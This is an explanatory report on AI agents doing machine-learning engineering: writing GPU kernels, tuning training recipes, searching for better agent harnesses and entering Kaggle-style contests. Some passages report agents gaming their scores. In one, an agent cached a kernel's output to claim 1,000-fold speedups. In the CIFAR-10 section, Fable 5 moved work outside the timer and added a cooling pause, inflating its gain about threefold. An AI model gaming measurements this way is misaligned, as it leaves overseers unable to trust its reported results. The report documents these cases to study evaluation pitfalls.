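In Shui and colleagues' tests, agents guided by people beat unguided agents on all five contest kernels. On two, the unguided agents' kernels were slower than FlashInfer's. People guided the agents by building the test software, picking out good reference code, and switching models or programming languages when progress stopped. But the unguided agents also used a different search program and ran for only 10 to 40 rounds per kernel, so the results don't isolate the effect of human help.

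Oliaro and colleagues compared an agent working without human direction to one that a person steered with short messages, using the same 26 attention cases and the same machine in the same week. The undirected agent worked for 62 hours, cost $660 and reached about half the speed of FlashAttention-3, making no progress after the first 45 hours. The steered agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. Each agent had only one run, and the steered agent had already spent two days on a related kernel.

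The steered agent made its last large gain with a person's help. It had concluded that it could not make the kernel any faster. After the person asked it a question, it profiled the code around the kernel, which it could have done at any time but had no reason to do. It found that every call wasted 2 to 5 microseconds filling an array. Removing this step raised the kernel's average speed from 1.02 to 1.13 times that of FlashAttention-3.

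*KLineage* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) argues that agents know the common optimizations by name but often don't know when each one works. For instance, loading several numbers at once works only if the data is aligned correctly in memory. The researchers had an agent take expert kernels apart one optimization at a time and record the conditions each one needed. An agent given these notes wrote kernels that averaged 1.12 times the speed of the vendors' own across five operations on two NVIDIA GPUs. Two rival systems that learn from their own attempts reached 0.25 and 0.54 times the vendors' speed.

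The notes came from expert kernels for the same five operations, so the 1.12 result shows that an agent can rebuild and slightly improve a known design. On five new operations on the H100, the agent with the notes did 1.73 times as well as an agent that had the expert source code instead. Experts can therefore help an agent through written notes, without supervising the run.

Agents have also succeeded working alone. Oliaro and colleagues mention an earlier self-directed agent, AVO, that beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% after exploring more than 500 directions in seven days. GPT-6-Astra, a newer model than those Shui and colleagues mainly used, also achieved its result on *D2K-Bench* without advice. Human guidance helped the models of early 2026 a lot, but how much it helps probably depends on the model and on how long the model is allowed to search.

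### What remains in a real system

A kernel is one part of a larger program, so a faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the running time. Amdahl's law gives the effect. If a kernel takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If a kernel takes 25% of a run's time, making it 4 times as fast cuts that share to 6.25% of the original time. The run then takes 81.25% as long as before, which makes it 1.23 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would be only 1.33 times as fast.

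The most direct evidence on production use comes from *FastKernels*, a benchmark that Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built from 47 kinds of model. They had five agents rewrite the kernels of 11 of these models for the B200 and compared the results with the kernels that production software uses. When the researchers tested the kernels separately, four of the agents averaged speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times, depending on the agent and the size of the component. Inside complete models, no agent averaged a speedup of more than 1.25 times.

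Amdahl's law explains much of the gap between the kernel speedups and the overall speedup. If every replaced kernel had become 6.6 times as fast, an overall speedup of 1.25 would mean that these kernels had taken about 24% of the running time. The overall gains were largest where the rewritten kernels had taken most of the running time, up to 2.2 times for a model that detects objects in images. Models that generate text ran within 6% of their speed with the production kernels.

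The rest of the shrinkage comes from kernels that failed. The researchers inserted 110 sets of winning kernels into the models, and only 22 ran correctly without changes. Some kernels were incompatible with the compiler that the production software uses. Others crashed on input sizes that the separate tests hadn't covered, and a few passed every separate test but still ruined the model's output. The researchers got the 1.25 times figure after removing the failing kernels.

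Kernels from the same agent could also give wrong results when combined. The largest components that the agents rewrote contain smaller ones, and 26 of the 71 winning large components gave wrong results when the agent's own smaller kernels ran inside them. When the agents rewrote the large components with their finished smaller kernels already in place, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80.

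Testing kernels separately even ranked the agents in the wrong order. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did at least as well as a rival agent, KDA, on kernels tested alone. But in complete models, KDA's kernels worked in all 11 and Claude Code's in only 6, even after the removals. KDA uses the same Claude model with extra steps for planning and review, so better software around the model can help it write kernels that work in complete models.

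### How false speedups arise

The agents in Luo and colleagues' project at one point reported speedups of more than 1,000 times on the mixture-of-experts kernel. The benchmark reused the same input arrays on every timed run, so an agent had made its kernel store the first answer, which was correct, and return it each time instead of recomputing it. The team then banned such tricks in every agent's instructions. Running the kernel on new inputs, as Li and colleagues do, exposes such tricks even if an agent ignores the instructions.

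Correctness tests with too few trials miss rare errors. After submitting their top-k indexer, Shui and colleagues found that it sometimes chose wrongly between tokens with nearly equal scores. Their usual test used three random trials per workload. A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs passes three trials 97% of the time, and catching it with 95% certainty takes about 300 trials. The team couldn't run that many trials on every version, so it used the long tests only as a final check on suspicious cases.

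Narrow tests cause similar problems. At one stage, the agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* had a kernel that passed all 40 test cases, and it treated the job as finished. Oliaro and colleagues asked whether those cases covered the ways people use the operation. On a fuller set, the kernel was correct on only 52 of 58 cases, and some outputs were wrong by a factor of nearly 500. Speed also varies with input size, so Han and colleagues test each kernel at several sizes and give the larger ones more weight.

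Timing noise can be mistaken for progress, as it was in METR's speedrun. The undirected agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* finished with a "new best" kernel that was byte-for-byte identical to one it had written eight steps earlier. It had timed the same code 54 times, and one lucky reading passed the threshold for an improvement. Data left in the GPU's cache by an earlier run can also make a kernel look faster than it would be in use. To guard against both problems, Oliaro and colleagues clear the cache before each measurement and time the two kernels being compared one after the other on the same idle GPU. They also repeated the full set of H200 tests in four independent batches, and the averages agreed to within 0.3%.

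## Tuning training recipes and hyperparameters

A faster kernel shortens each training step without changing what the model learns in it. A better training recipe can let the model learn more per step, so it needs fewer steps. The recipe covers the shape of the network, the data, the rule for updating the network, how the work is spread over GPUs, and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are numbers that someone has to choose before training starts, unlike the parameters, or weights, which training adjusts.

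### What there is to tune

At each step, the training program measures the model's loss on a batch of data and calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The simplest update is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If the learning rate is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss may grow, while a rate that is too low makes training take more steps than necessary. The best rate usually falls as training goes on, so engineers write a learning-rate schedule that typically raises the rate during a short warm-up, holds it steady and then lowers it towards zero.

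An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Both have hyperparameters, such as how quickly the averages discount older gradients.

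The settings also interact. A larger batch usually needs a different learning rate, for example, so tuning one setting at a time can miss the best combination. Trying every combination is impractical because fourteen hyperparameters with five values each give about 6.1 billion combinations, which would take about 58,000 years to test at 12 training runs an hour.

### Classical tuners and agents

Engineers automated hyperparameter search long before language models could help. Random search, the usual baseline, tries settings at random. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common a setting is in each group, then tries settings with a high ratio of the first estimate to the second. CMA-ES samples settings from a multivariate normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the samples that scored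 well. Bayesian optimization, the family that includes TPE, often uses a statistical model to predict the scores of untried settings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

All of these choose values within ranges set in advance. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fixed policy, because the rule for choosing the next trial from past results stays the same throughout the search. A person tuning by hand changes the whole strategy as evidence arrives, and an agent can do the same. It can also rewrite the optimizer, work out from a log why a run crashed, and use what it has learned from published papers. But it has no exact record of how uncertain it should be about untried settings, and language models are often poor at judging this.

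### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a minimal version of such an agent, in early 2026. It has three files. The first prepares the data, and the agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes for the agent.

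The agent edits the training file, trains for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit if the score improves. techntrek (2026), a programming blog, reports a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text held back from training, and lower is better. It does not depend on how the model divides text into tokens, so the agent can change that too and still compare scores.

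Garry's List, a website, reproduces Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments, from which the agent kept 15 changes. Many of these are ordinary tuning. The agent halved the batch size so that more steps fitted into five minutes, lengthened the final decline of the learning rate and added a warm-up. Other changes altered how much earlier text some layers can use, or a constant in the encoding of word positions. Fortune (2026) describes a longer run in which the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This is better evidence than the agent's own scores, because changes that helped the small model only by luck probably would not have helped the larger one.

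*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop in which several agents each handle part of the recipe. People did not choose any trials after launch, and the agents improved all three starting recipes.

### Hundreds of cheap trials

None of this shows that an agent tunes better than TPE would. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested that on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file, set a range for each, and gave every method three runs, each with 24 hours of training on one GPU. The starting recipe scores about 0.991.

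| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
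| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 performs worse than TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error, so the two are better described as tied. The smaller Qwen model did much worse when it could change only the 14 settings. It tried only tiny changes to the starting recipe and hardly improved on it, while random search covered the space.

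The comparison left out the time the language models spent thinking, which favoured the agents. But the agents had no tools and could not look up papers, and the classical tuners searched within sensible ranges that people had chosen. Opus 4.6 is also several generations old now.

Centaur beat both of its components. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30% of them the language model is given the proposal and the state of the search and may override the proposal. In one case the language model changed a proposed batch of 61 sequences to 64, a size that suits GPU hardware, and switched to an attention pattern that needs less memory. With a different language model in control of 80% of the trials, the average score was 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone. Brunzema and colleagues give the agent more control over the search. Their agent, Sara, runs a Bayesian optimizer as a tool and can change its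 ranges or objectives during the search. Sara matches standard Bayesian optimization when given no information about the problem and does better when given a description of it in words.

A test on abstract problems shows how much of an agent's success comes from prior knowledge. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave language models and CMA-ES 48 mathematical functions to minimize. The open model gpt-oss-120b beat CMA-ES on 11 of them with 50 evaluations and on 9 with 100. The model had no relevant literature to recall, and CMA-ES made better use of the extra evaluations. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Opus 5 to improve a tuner, and the agent's best-reviewed answer was a classical Bayesian optimizer.

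### A few expensive trials

Most methods in Ferreira and colleagues' test had 300 or more trials each. Agents do better against classical tuners when trials are scarce. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 tasks taken from published research code. A score of 0 matches the starting settings and 1 matches the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while random search scored −0.03 and TPE scored −0.11.

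The scoring exaggerates the gap because only the fifth trial counts. An agent can reuse its best settings for that trial, whereas a random search draws new ones at random. A tuner that learns only from scores has also learned very little after four trials. The difference was small when *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared TPE with a language-model tuner over 30 trials on one small training problem, using the same metric as autoresearch, bits per byte. The language model reached 0.9780 on its tenth trial, and TPE's best was 0.9808, on its 22nd.

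*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for agents. Its agent, built at Amazon, tunes the speed of large training jobs rather than the quality of the model. It chooses how to split the model across GPUs, what to keep in memory or recalculate, and which kernels to use. One trial can occupy 128 GPUs. For each model, the agent and the classical tuners had the same limit on GPU hours, equal to 30 runs of the starting recipe.

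On MiniMax-M2, the agent raised training speed by an average of 164%, compared with 56% for the best classical tuner. On GLM-4.5, the figures were 34% and 8%. The agent also used less than half as many GPU hours. Part of its advantage on MiniMax-M2 came from being able to change more settings, but on GLM-4.5 the classical tuners could also change every setting behind the agent's success. The classical tuners spent most of their trials on combinations that ran out of memory or were plainly slow, while the agent identified what the GPUs were waiting for and changed the relevant settings together.

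Each method had only three attempts per model. The strongest statistical evidence this comparison can give is for all three of the agent's results to beat all three of a rival's. That would happen by chance 1 time in 20, since there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three.

How the agent compares with experts depends on its starting recipe. On Amazon's own jobs, the agent's recipes ran on average 1.7 times as fast as those tuned by the company's experts, although Fan and colleagues had developed the agent on the same models. It sped up four of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes by 7% to 26%. MiniMax-M2's public recipe was written for a different kind of training on twice as many GPUs, which left much room for improvement. Two other recipes were vendor benchmarks for the hardware in use, and the agent sped up one by 7% and the other not at all.

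A faster setting can also damage the model without causing an error. One option, for example, speeds up training by dropping some tokens. Fan and colleagues therefore check each recipe with a program that the agent can't edit. In their tests, it caught all 29 forbidden settings and all five faults in how the model calculates its output. It missed all nine other coding faults, most of which affected only the weight updates. The researchers recommend a full training run before relying on a tuned recipe.

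### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers a much longer search, in which the agents could rewrite the optimizer. It used a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps, so only better learning per step improves the score. METR's study measured training time, so faster code could also improve the score there. Prime Intellect tested 18 models in a total of 153 runs, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. In its earlier experiments, agents with internet access had relied too much on other contestants' submissions.

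Every run began from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps to reach a loss of 3.28. The human record was 2,600 steps. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so the share of the gap it closed is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run in days | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
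| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 comes from a run that was three times as long. After 24 hours, the two were 35 steps apart, less than the typical 54-step difference between two runs of the same model.

The human record is less certain than the agents' results because the contest had not yet accepted it. The contest had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needs 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter test. If the human recipe would also need 40 more steps under that test, Fable 5 closed 87% of the gap in steps rather than 82%. The equivalent share of the human work is probably smaller, because later improvements usually take more labour than early ones.

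No run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes resembled published ones, such as limiting the size of updates, averaging the weights near the end of training, and keeping the learning rate high for longer. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new methods reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the contest.

Most models found similar ideas, but their results differed because of how they ran experiments. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. The better agents retested ideas that had failed under an older recipe and removed parts that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that had each made things worse alone, and some pairs helped. One late retest saved 31 steps.

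### Luck in picking the best of many runs

Seed noise makes the top scorer among 100 equally good recipes look, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. This overestimate grows with the number of recipes, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 recipes to 3.2 for 1,000. If Φ(z) is the chance that one recipe scores less than z standard deviations better than average, the chance that all n recipes do is Φ(z)ⁿ.

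To guard against lucky passes, Prime Intellect trains each claimed record eight times and requires an average loss below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 under the target. It estimates the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand. That chance corresponds to a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.00046 for the eight-run average and, multiplying by √8, about 0.0013 for a single run.

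Suppose 100 recipes each have a true loss of exactly 3.28, so none should pass. If each is run once, the best run will come in at about 3.2768, which looks like a comfortable record. About 14 of the 100 would pass if the test required only one run below 3.27859. If it required an average below 3.27859 over eight runs, each recipe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

Even this rule weakens if an agent submits everything it tries. With 100 worthless claims, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or almost 10%. Testing them all would also take 800 training runs. The stronger agents instead ran most ideas once, borderline ideas three times, and only the most promising ideas eight times. If 100 ideas get one run each, 20 of them get two more, and three get eight fresh runs, the total is 164 runs and only three claims reach the final test.

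Agents can also reduce the noise. The noise estimate in Prime Intellect's instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, they found that two training runs with the same seed differ much less than two with different seeds. By testing the old and new recipes on the same seed, they could detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

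Fan and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs on 128 GPUs, so in their comparison with other tuners, they required a recipe to beat the current best by at least 3% and by at least three times the standard deviation between identical runs. The agent made 8 to 13 launches per attempt on average, and the best of 13 equally good runs would be expected to look only about 1.7 standard deviations better than average by luck. The wide margin also discards real gains of 1% or 2%.

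Luck also affects comparisons between agents. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the best one after a day. If two runs typically end up 54 steps apart, the best of three will be about 40 steps better than the model's average, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that stage.

### CIFAR-10 and Anthropic's training-code task

In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train a network on one A100 GPU to classify small photographs with 94% accuracy, and the shortest training time wins. Testers gave Fable 5 the record-holding program, which takes 1.978 seconds. Fable 5's best version took 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less. The testers confirmed this by running the new version 200 times.

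The old record came from Hiverge, a company that builds an AI system for discovering algorithms. That system probably produced the record, in which case Fable 5 beat another AI system's work. The best earlier program, by the human engineer Keller Jordan, takes 2.59 seconds. Fable 5 did not start from that program, so its result is weak evidence of how it compares with Jordan.

Fable 5's main idea, used in four of its five attempts, was to train first on images shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, which have 44% fewer pixels, and to enlarge them later. Engineers had long done this with bigger image sets, but nobody had done it in this contest. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but never tried it. In one case, this was because Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that a known program already used it.

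Neither of those two models could improve the record, so the testers gave them Jordan's program instead. The models cut its time by about 23%, but mostly by shortening training that the testers had lengthened to make sure it reached 94%.

All three models also tried to game the timing. Fable 5 prepared the training images before the clock started, which would have brought its time down to 1.766 seconds. In other attempts, it submitted the same program repeatedly in the hope of getting a faster machine, and it added a 60-second pause before timing began so that the GPU could cool down. The automatic scoring showed an improvement of about 22%, nearly three times the real one. These tricks often began after Fable 5 had declared its work finished and the harness had prompted it to continue. An agent that has budget left but no good ideas is a particular risk when the timing is easy to game.

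Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a much larger gain. Claude sped up training code by a factor of about 52, on a task where a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of four. If each further factor of four took as long as the first, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to match Claude's speedup. The actual time would probably be longer, because gains get harder to find. Anthropic measured the result itself, and code that a person can make four times as fast in a few hours was far from optimized at the start, so the result is hard to compare with a 7.6% gain on a record.

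### Searching for a better harness

The harness is code too, so an agent can tune it in the same way. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco tested this with the company's own agent, AIDE, which improves programs by building a tree of edited versions. They started with a simplified AIDE and had Weco's full production agent, which took people two years to develop, propose changes to the simplified version's code in a loop. The loop ran each new version on a fixed set of engineering tasks with a fixed budget, and kept it if its average score on hidden data beat the best so far.

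After eight days, the loop had accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and the score had risen from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the hand-built production agent. One change made the agent alternate between several styles of solution instead of always refining the current best. Another replaced the full history in the agent's prompts with a short summary, which made the prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for trials.

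The score of 0.778 is the best of many noisy measurements, so luck has probably inflated it. Four outside benchmarks, one of which consists of a single task, are a better test because they played no part in the selection. The final version matched or beat the hand-built agent on all four. The version from halfway through the search did best on two of them, however, so the later changes may have added little general improvement. The hand-built agent also has to work with the features of a commercial product, a constraint the automated search did not face.

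Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. The halfway version directed the search in three runs, and the hand-built agent directed it in three others. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and they call the result inconclusive.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives more reason for caution about agent-written harnesses. The best harness in the paper, written by Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Code, but its whole lead came from fixing one more bug. The two best harnesses built with OpenAI's Codex each scored below 0.1 when run with a different model. A company that changes models every few months would have to retest such a harness each time, and perhaps repeat the search.

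## Building predictive models for fixed datasets

In a prediction task, the worker, human or agent, usually starts with only a dataset and a metric, whereas tuning starts from a working training program. The dataset contains examples with known answers, such as customer records that show who later cancelled. The worker trains a model on these examples and submits predictions for others whose answers are hidden. A scoring program then compares the predictions with the true answers.

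Workers normally set aside some of the known examples as a validation set for choosing between models. Many also combine several models into an ensemble, for instance by averaging their predictions. An ensemble often beats its best member because the members make different mistakes.

### How MLE-bench awards medals

MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of 75 past Kaggle contests, is the most widely used test of this work. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) began with 5,673 finished contests and dropped those run by Kaggle's users, which left 586. They then screened these by hand for relevance to modern engineering and for scoring they could reproduce. They estimated that an experienced engineer today would need under 2 hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the 75 contests, 2 to 10 hours for 38, and more than 10 hours for 15, not counting training time.

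In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours per contest. It can check the format of its predictions as often as it likes, but these checks don't give it a score. It must train a model rather than write down answers from memory, and it may not look at solutions online. The scoring program calculates where the agent's result would have ranked on the contest's final leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules.

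| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent must place 200th or better for bronze, 100th for silver and 14th for gold, so any medal means beating at least 90% of the field. With 240 teams, 96th place is enough for bronze, which means beating only 60%.

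The medal rate is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Almost no individual could achieve a very high rate, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had won medals in 75 different contests.

### Medal rates in 2026

The best agent in the 2024 paper won medals in 16.9% of contests. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 65.3%, using one H200 GPU for 12 hours, half the standard time. Its agent drafts several solutions, edits the promising ones and repairs programs that crash. When one line of work stalls, the agent borrows ideas from others.

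*ScienceFlow* (2026), *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) later reported higher rates. *Praxist* also tested Claude Code.

| Agent | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|
| MLEvolve, 12 hours | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow, 24 hours | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 73.3% |
| Pro² Agent, 48 hours | 76.0% |
| Praxist | 80.0% |

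Each team measured its own agent, and the models and budgets differ, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Praxist's rate is higher than the 76.0% that Chen and colleagues call the highest reported on the full set. Praxist also won 49 gold medals to Claude Code's 34, and its model fees were about $41 per contest, compared with $512 for Claude Code.

The Claude Code result is probably the most useful one for an engineer choosing a tool. Claude Code is a commercial product with no special features for contests, and a rival agent's developers measured its performance. The result suggests that a strong model in an ordinary harness can now win a medal in nearly three quarters of these contests.

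MLEvolve won medals less often as the work got longer, with medals in 80.3% of the contests in the shortest group, 64.0% in the middle group and 46.7% in the longest. It beat the median human entry in 76.0% of all contests.

Running the same agent again may not help much. ScienceFlow won medals in an average of 70.2% of contests, or about 53 per run. Only 54 contests yielded a medal in any of its three runs, so it failed on nearly the same 21 every time. In 2024, however, eight attempts doubled the best agent's rate to 34.1%. More time within a run still helped ScienceFlow, which had a medal-winning result in only 35 contests after four hours.

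Stored experience can account for a large part of a score. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent won medals in 17 of the 22 easiest contests after building up notes over several rounds, compared with 9 in a single pass without notes. Du and colleagues gave MLEvolve a hand-picked list of suitable models for each type of task and a memory of its own attempts. It won medals in 18 of the 22 contests with these aids and 15 without them. An agent working with a company's dataset for the first time is in a situation closer to that of the runs without notes.

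A medal rate also hides how close two agents are. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the paper's own agent won medals in 16 of the 22 easiest contests and an older agent won them in 13, but their continuous scores differed by only 1.4%. Of the 17 contests in *MLE-World* (2026), one accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals and nine produced no medals of any kind. One method's gold medal rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than another's, but its average leaderboard percentile was 4.4 points lower. Gold can also require a perfect score, as in a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams tied for first place.

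### What a medal leaves out

The contests are old, so agents use methods that the original contestants didn't have. But the contestants often had weeks or months, and Kaggle typically let them submit up to five entries a day and see a score for each. A medal shows that the agent's result would have ranked well at the time. It doesn't show how the agent would do against the same people using today's tools.

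Winning solutions are also online, and a model may have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this and found no correlation between its familiarity with a contest's pages and its score. When they rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make the contests hard to recognize, its medal rate went from 8.5% to 8.4%. But GPT-4o seldom won a medal with either version. The results don't rule out that much stronger models benefit from strategies they remember, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that they do.

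The agent's test often differs from the one the contestants took. Kaggle frequently keeps the original test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues built new tests from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. They confirmed that each contest's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new tests. That supports comparing scores on average, but where the leaderboard is crowded, a small difference between the tests could change whether the agent earns a medal. Because the new tests come from public data, a model may also have seen the answers in training.

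A contest supplies clean data, a clear question and a metric. In a real project, deciding what to predict and how to score it can be a large part of the work, and contest medals don't measure how well an agent does this.

### Six current research problems

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with more recent human work on six problems for which people had set the best published result between 2023 and 2026. Six agents attempted each problem, once with a collection of reference papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had 24 hours on a single V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and could submit up to ten solutions for scoring.

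| Problem and metric | Best human result | Best agent result | Configurations that reached the human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in text (GoEmotions), F1 | 0.5518 | 0.5635 | 8 of 12 |
| Bird species in photographs (CUB200), accuracy | 0.9310 | 0.9355 | 1 of 12 |
| Weather forecasting, error | 0.2170 | 0.2070 | 1 of 12 |
| Classifying items in a network (ogbn-arxiv), accuracy | 0.7803 | 0.7709 | 0 of 12 |
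| Predicting links in a network (ogbl-ppa), Hits@100 | 0.7655 | 0.6488 | 0 of 12 |
| Transformer temperatures (ETTh1), error | 0.3748 | 0.5047 | 0 of 12 |

Higher is better for every metric except the two errors. Ten configurations matched or beat the human result, eight of them on the emotion task. On ETTh1, a record of temperatures in electricity transformers, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the human result. On ogbl-ppa, the best agent scored 15.2% below the human result.

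The small number of competing human methods doesn't explain the emotion result. Yang and colleagues collected 24 for that task, the fewest for any of the six, but only 27 for ogbl-ppa, where every agent fell far short.

The comparison is biased in both directions. An agent received a score for each of its ten solutions and only the best counted, so a narrow win, such as the one on bird photographs by less than half a percentage point, could be luck. But the published human methods didn't have to fit into 24 hours on one V100, so more computing might close some of the gap on the harder tasks.

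MLEvolve had the worst average rank of the six agents on these current research problems, despite its strong medal rate in another set-up. The harness may not be the cause, because here it ran on GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and on a slower GPU.

### How closely agents follow human designs

Yang and colleagues also measured how far the agents' methods differ from human ones. For each problem, language models read the human methods' code and grouped the parts that do the same job into modules, and human experts corrected the grouping. An image classifier might have one module for the network, one for the training loss and one for combining predictions. A method is then a list of choices, one per module. The distance between an agent's method a and the set of human methods H is

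d(a, H) = the smallest number of modules in which a differs from any one method in H

If a problem has five modules and an agent's method matches the closest human method in four of them, its distance is 1. The measure ignores hyperparameters and small differences in code.

By this measure, 45.3% of the agents' methods match a human method exactly and another 28.4% differ in one module. Overall, 96.8% fall inside the human design space, meaning that they can be described using modules found in human methods. None of the 23 methods outside the space ranked in the top quarter for its problem. The best agent method was at distance 3 on weather forecasting and at distance 0 or 1 on each of the other five problems.

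The 96.8% figure is weaker evidence of imitation than it sounds. When an agent made a choice that no human had made but that fitted an existing module, Yang and colleagues added the choice to the space and counted the method as inside. Such choices were rare, making up 4.7% of all choices in the methods inside the space. The figure also has no human comparison, because the space was built from the human methods and so contains all of them. Most new human methods may well be recombinations too. A useful control would be to build the space without the newest human papers and count how many of their methods fall outside it.

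The exact matches and the narrow search are better evidence. Each configuration produced up to ten solutions, but the median number of different designs tried was only 3.5. All ten winning configurations used an ensemble in their best method, which is a standard way to gain a little accuracy without a new idea. MLEvolve tried methods less like human ones and did worse. Of its methods, 57.2% were at least three modules away from any human method.

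Providing the reference papers had no clear effect. Scores rose in 20 of the 36 matched pairs, fell in 15 and stayed the same in one. But the agents opened only 5.4% of the references they received, and only two of the 60 configurations with internet access searched for existing methods for their problem. The result therefore reflects how little the agents read more than how useful the papers are. An instruction to study the leading methods first would be easy to try.

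### Seven tasks on one GPU

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents much less time and no internet access, so they had to rely on what they already knew. They had 40 to 120 minutes per task on one A100 GPU. Each agent received a working but weak training script and had to build a better model from scratch. Only the segmentation task, which involves labelling every pixel of an image, allowed pretrained networks. Each agent attempted each task five times, for a total of 245 runs.

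| Task and metric | Starting script | Best agent's average | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 2.120 |
| Image classification, accuracy | 0.343 | 0.690 | 0.627 |
| Segmentation, overlap with true regions | 0.660 | 0.832 | none comparable |
| Molecule graphs, AUROC | 0.706 | 0.778 | 0.848 |
| Forest type from tabular data, accuracy | 0.806 | 0.972 | 0.969 |
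| ETTh1 forecasting, error (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.375 |
| News classification, accuracy | 0.793 | 0.932 | 0.905 |

Kampa and colleagues conclude that agents do better on text and image classification, which are common in training data, and worse on graphs and segmentation. They warn that the published results come from different setups. The news result, for example, is from a 2015 paper, so beating it doesn't show that an agent matches a specialist today.

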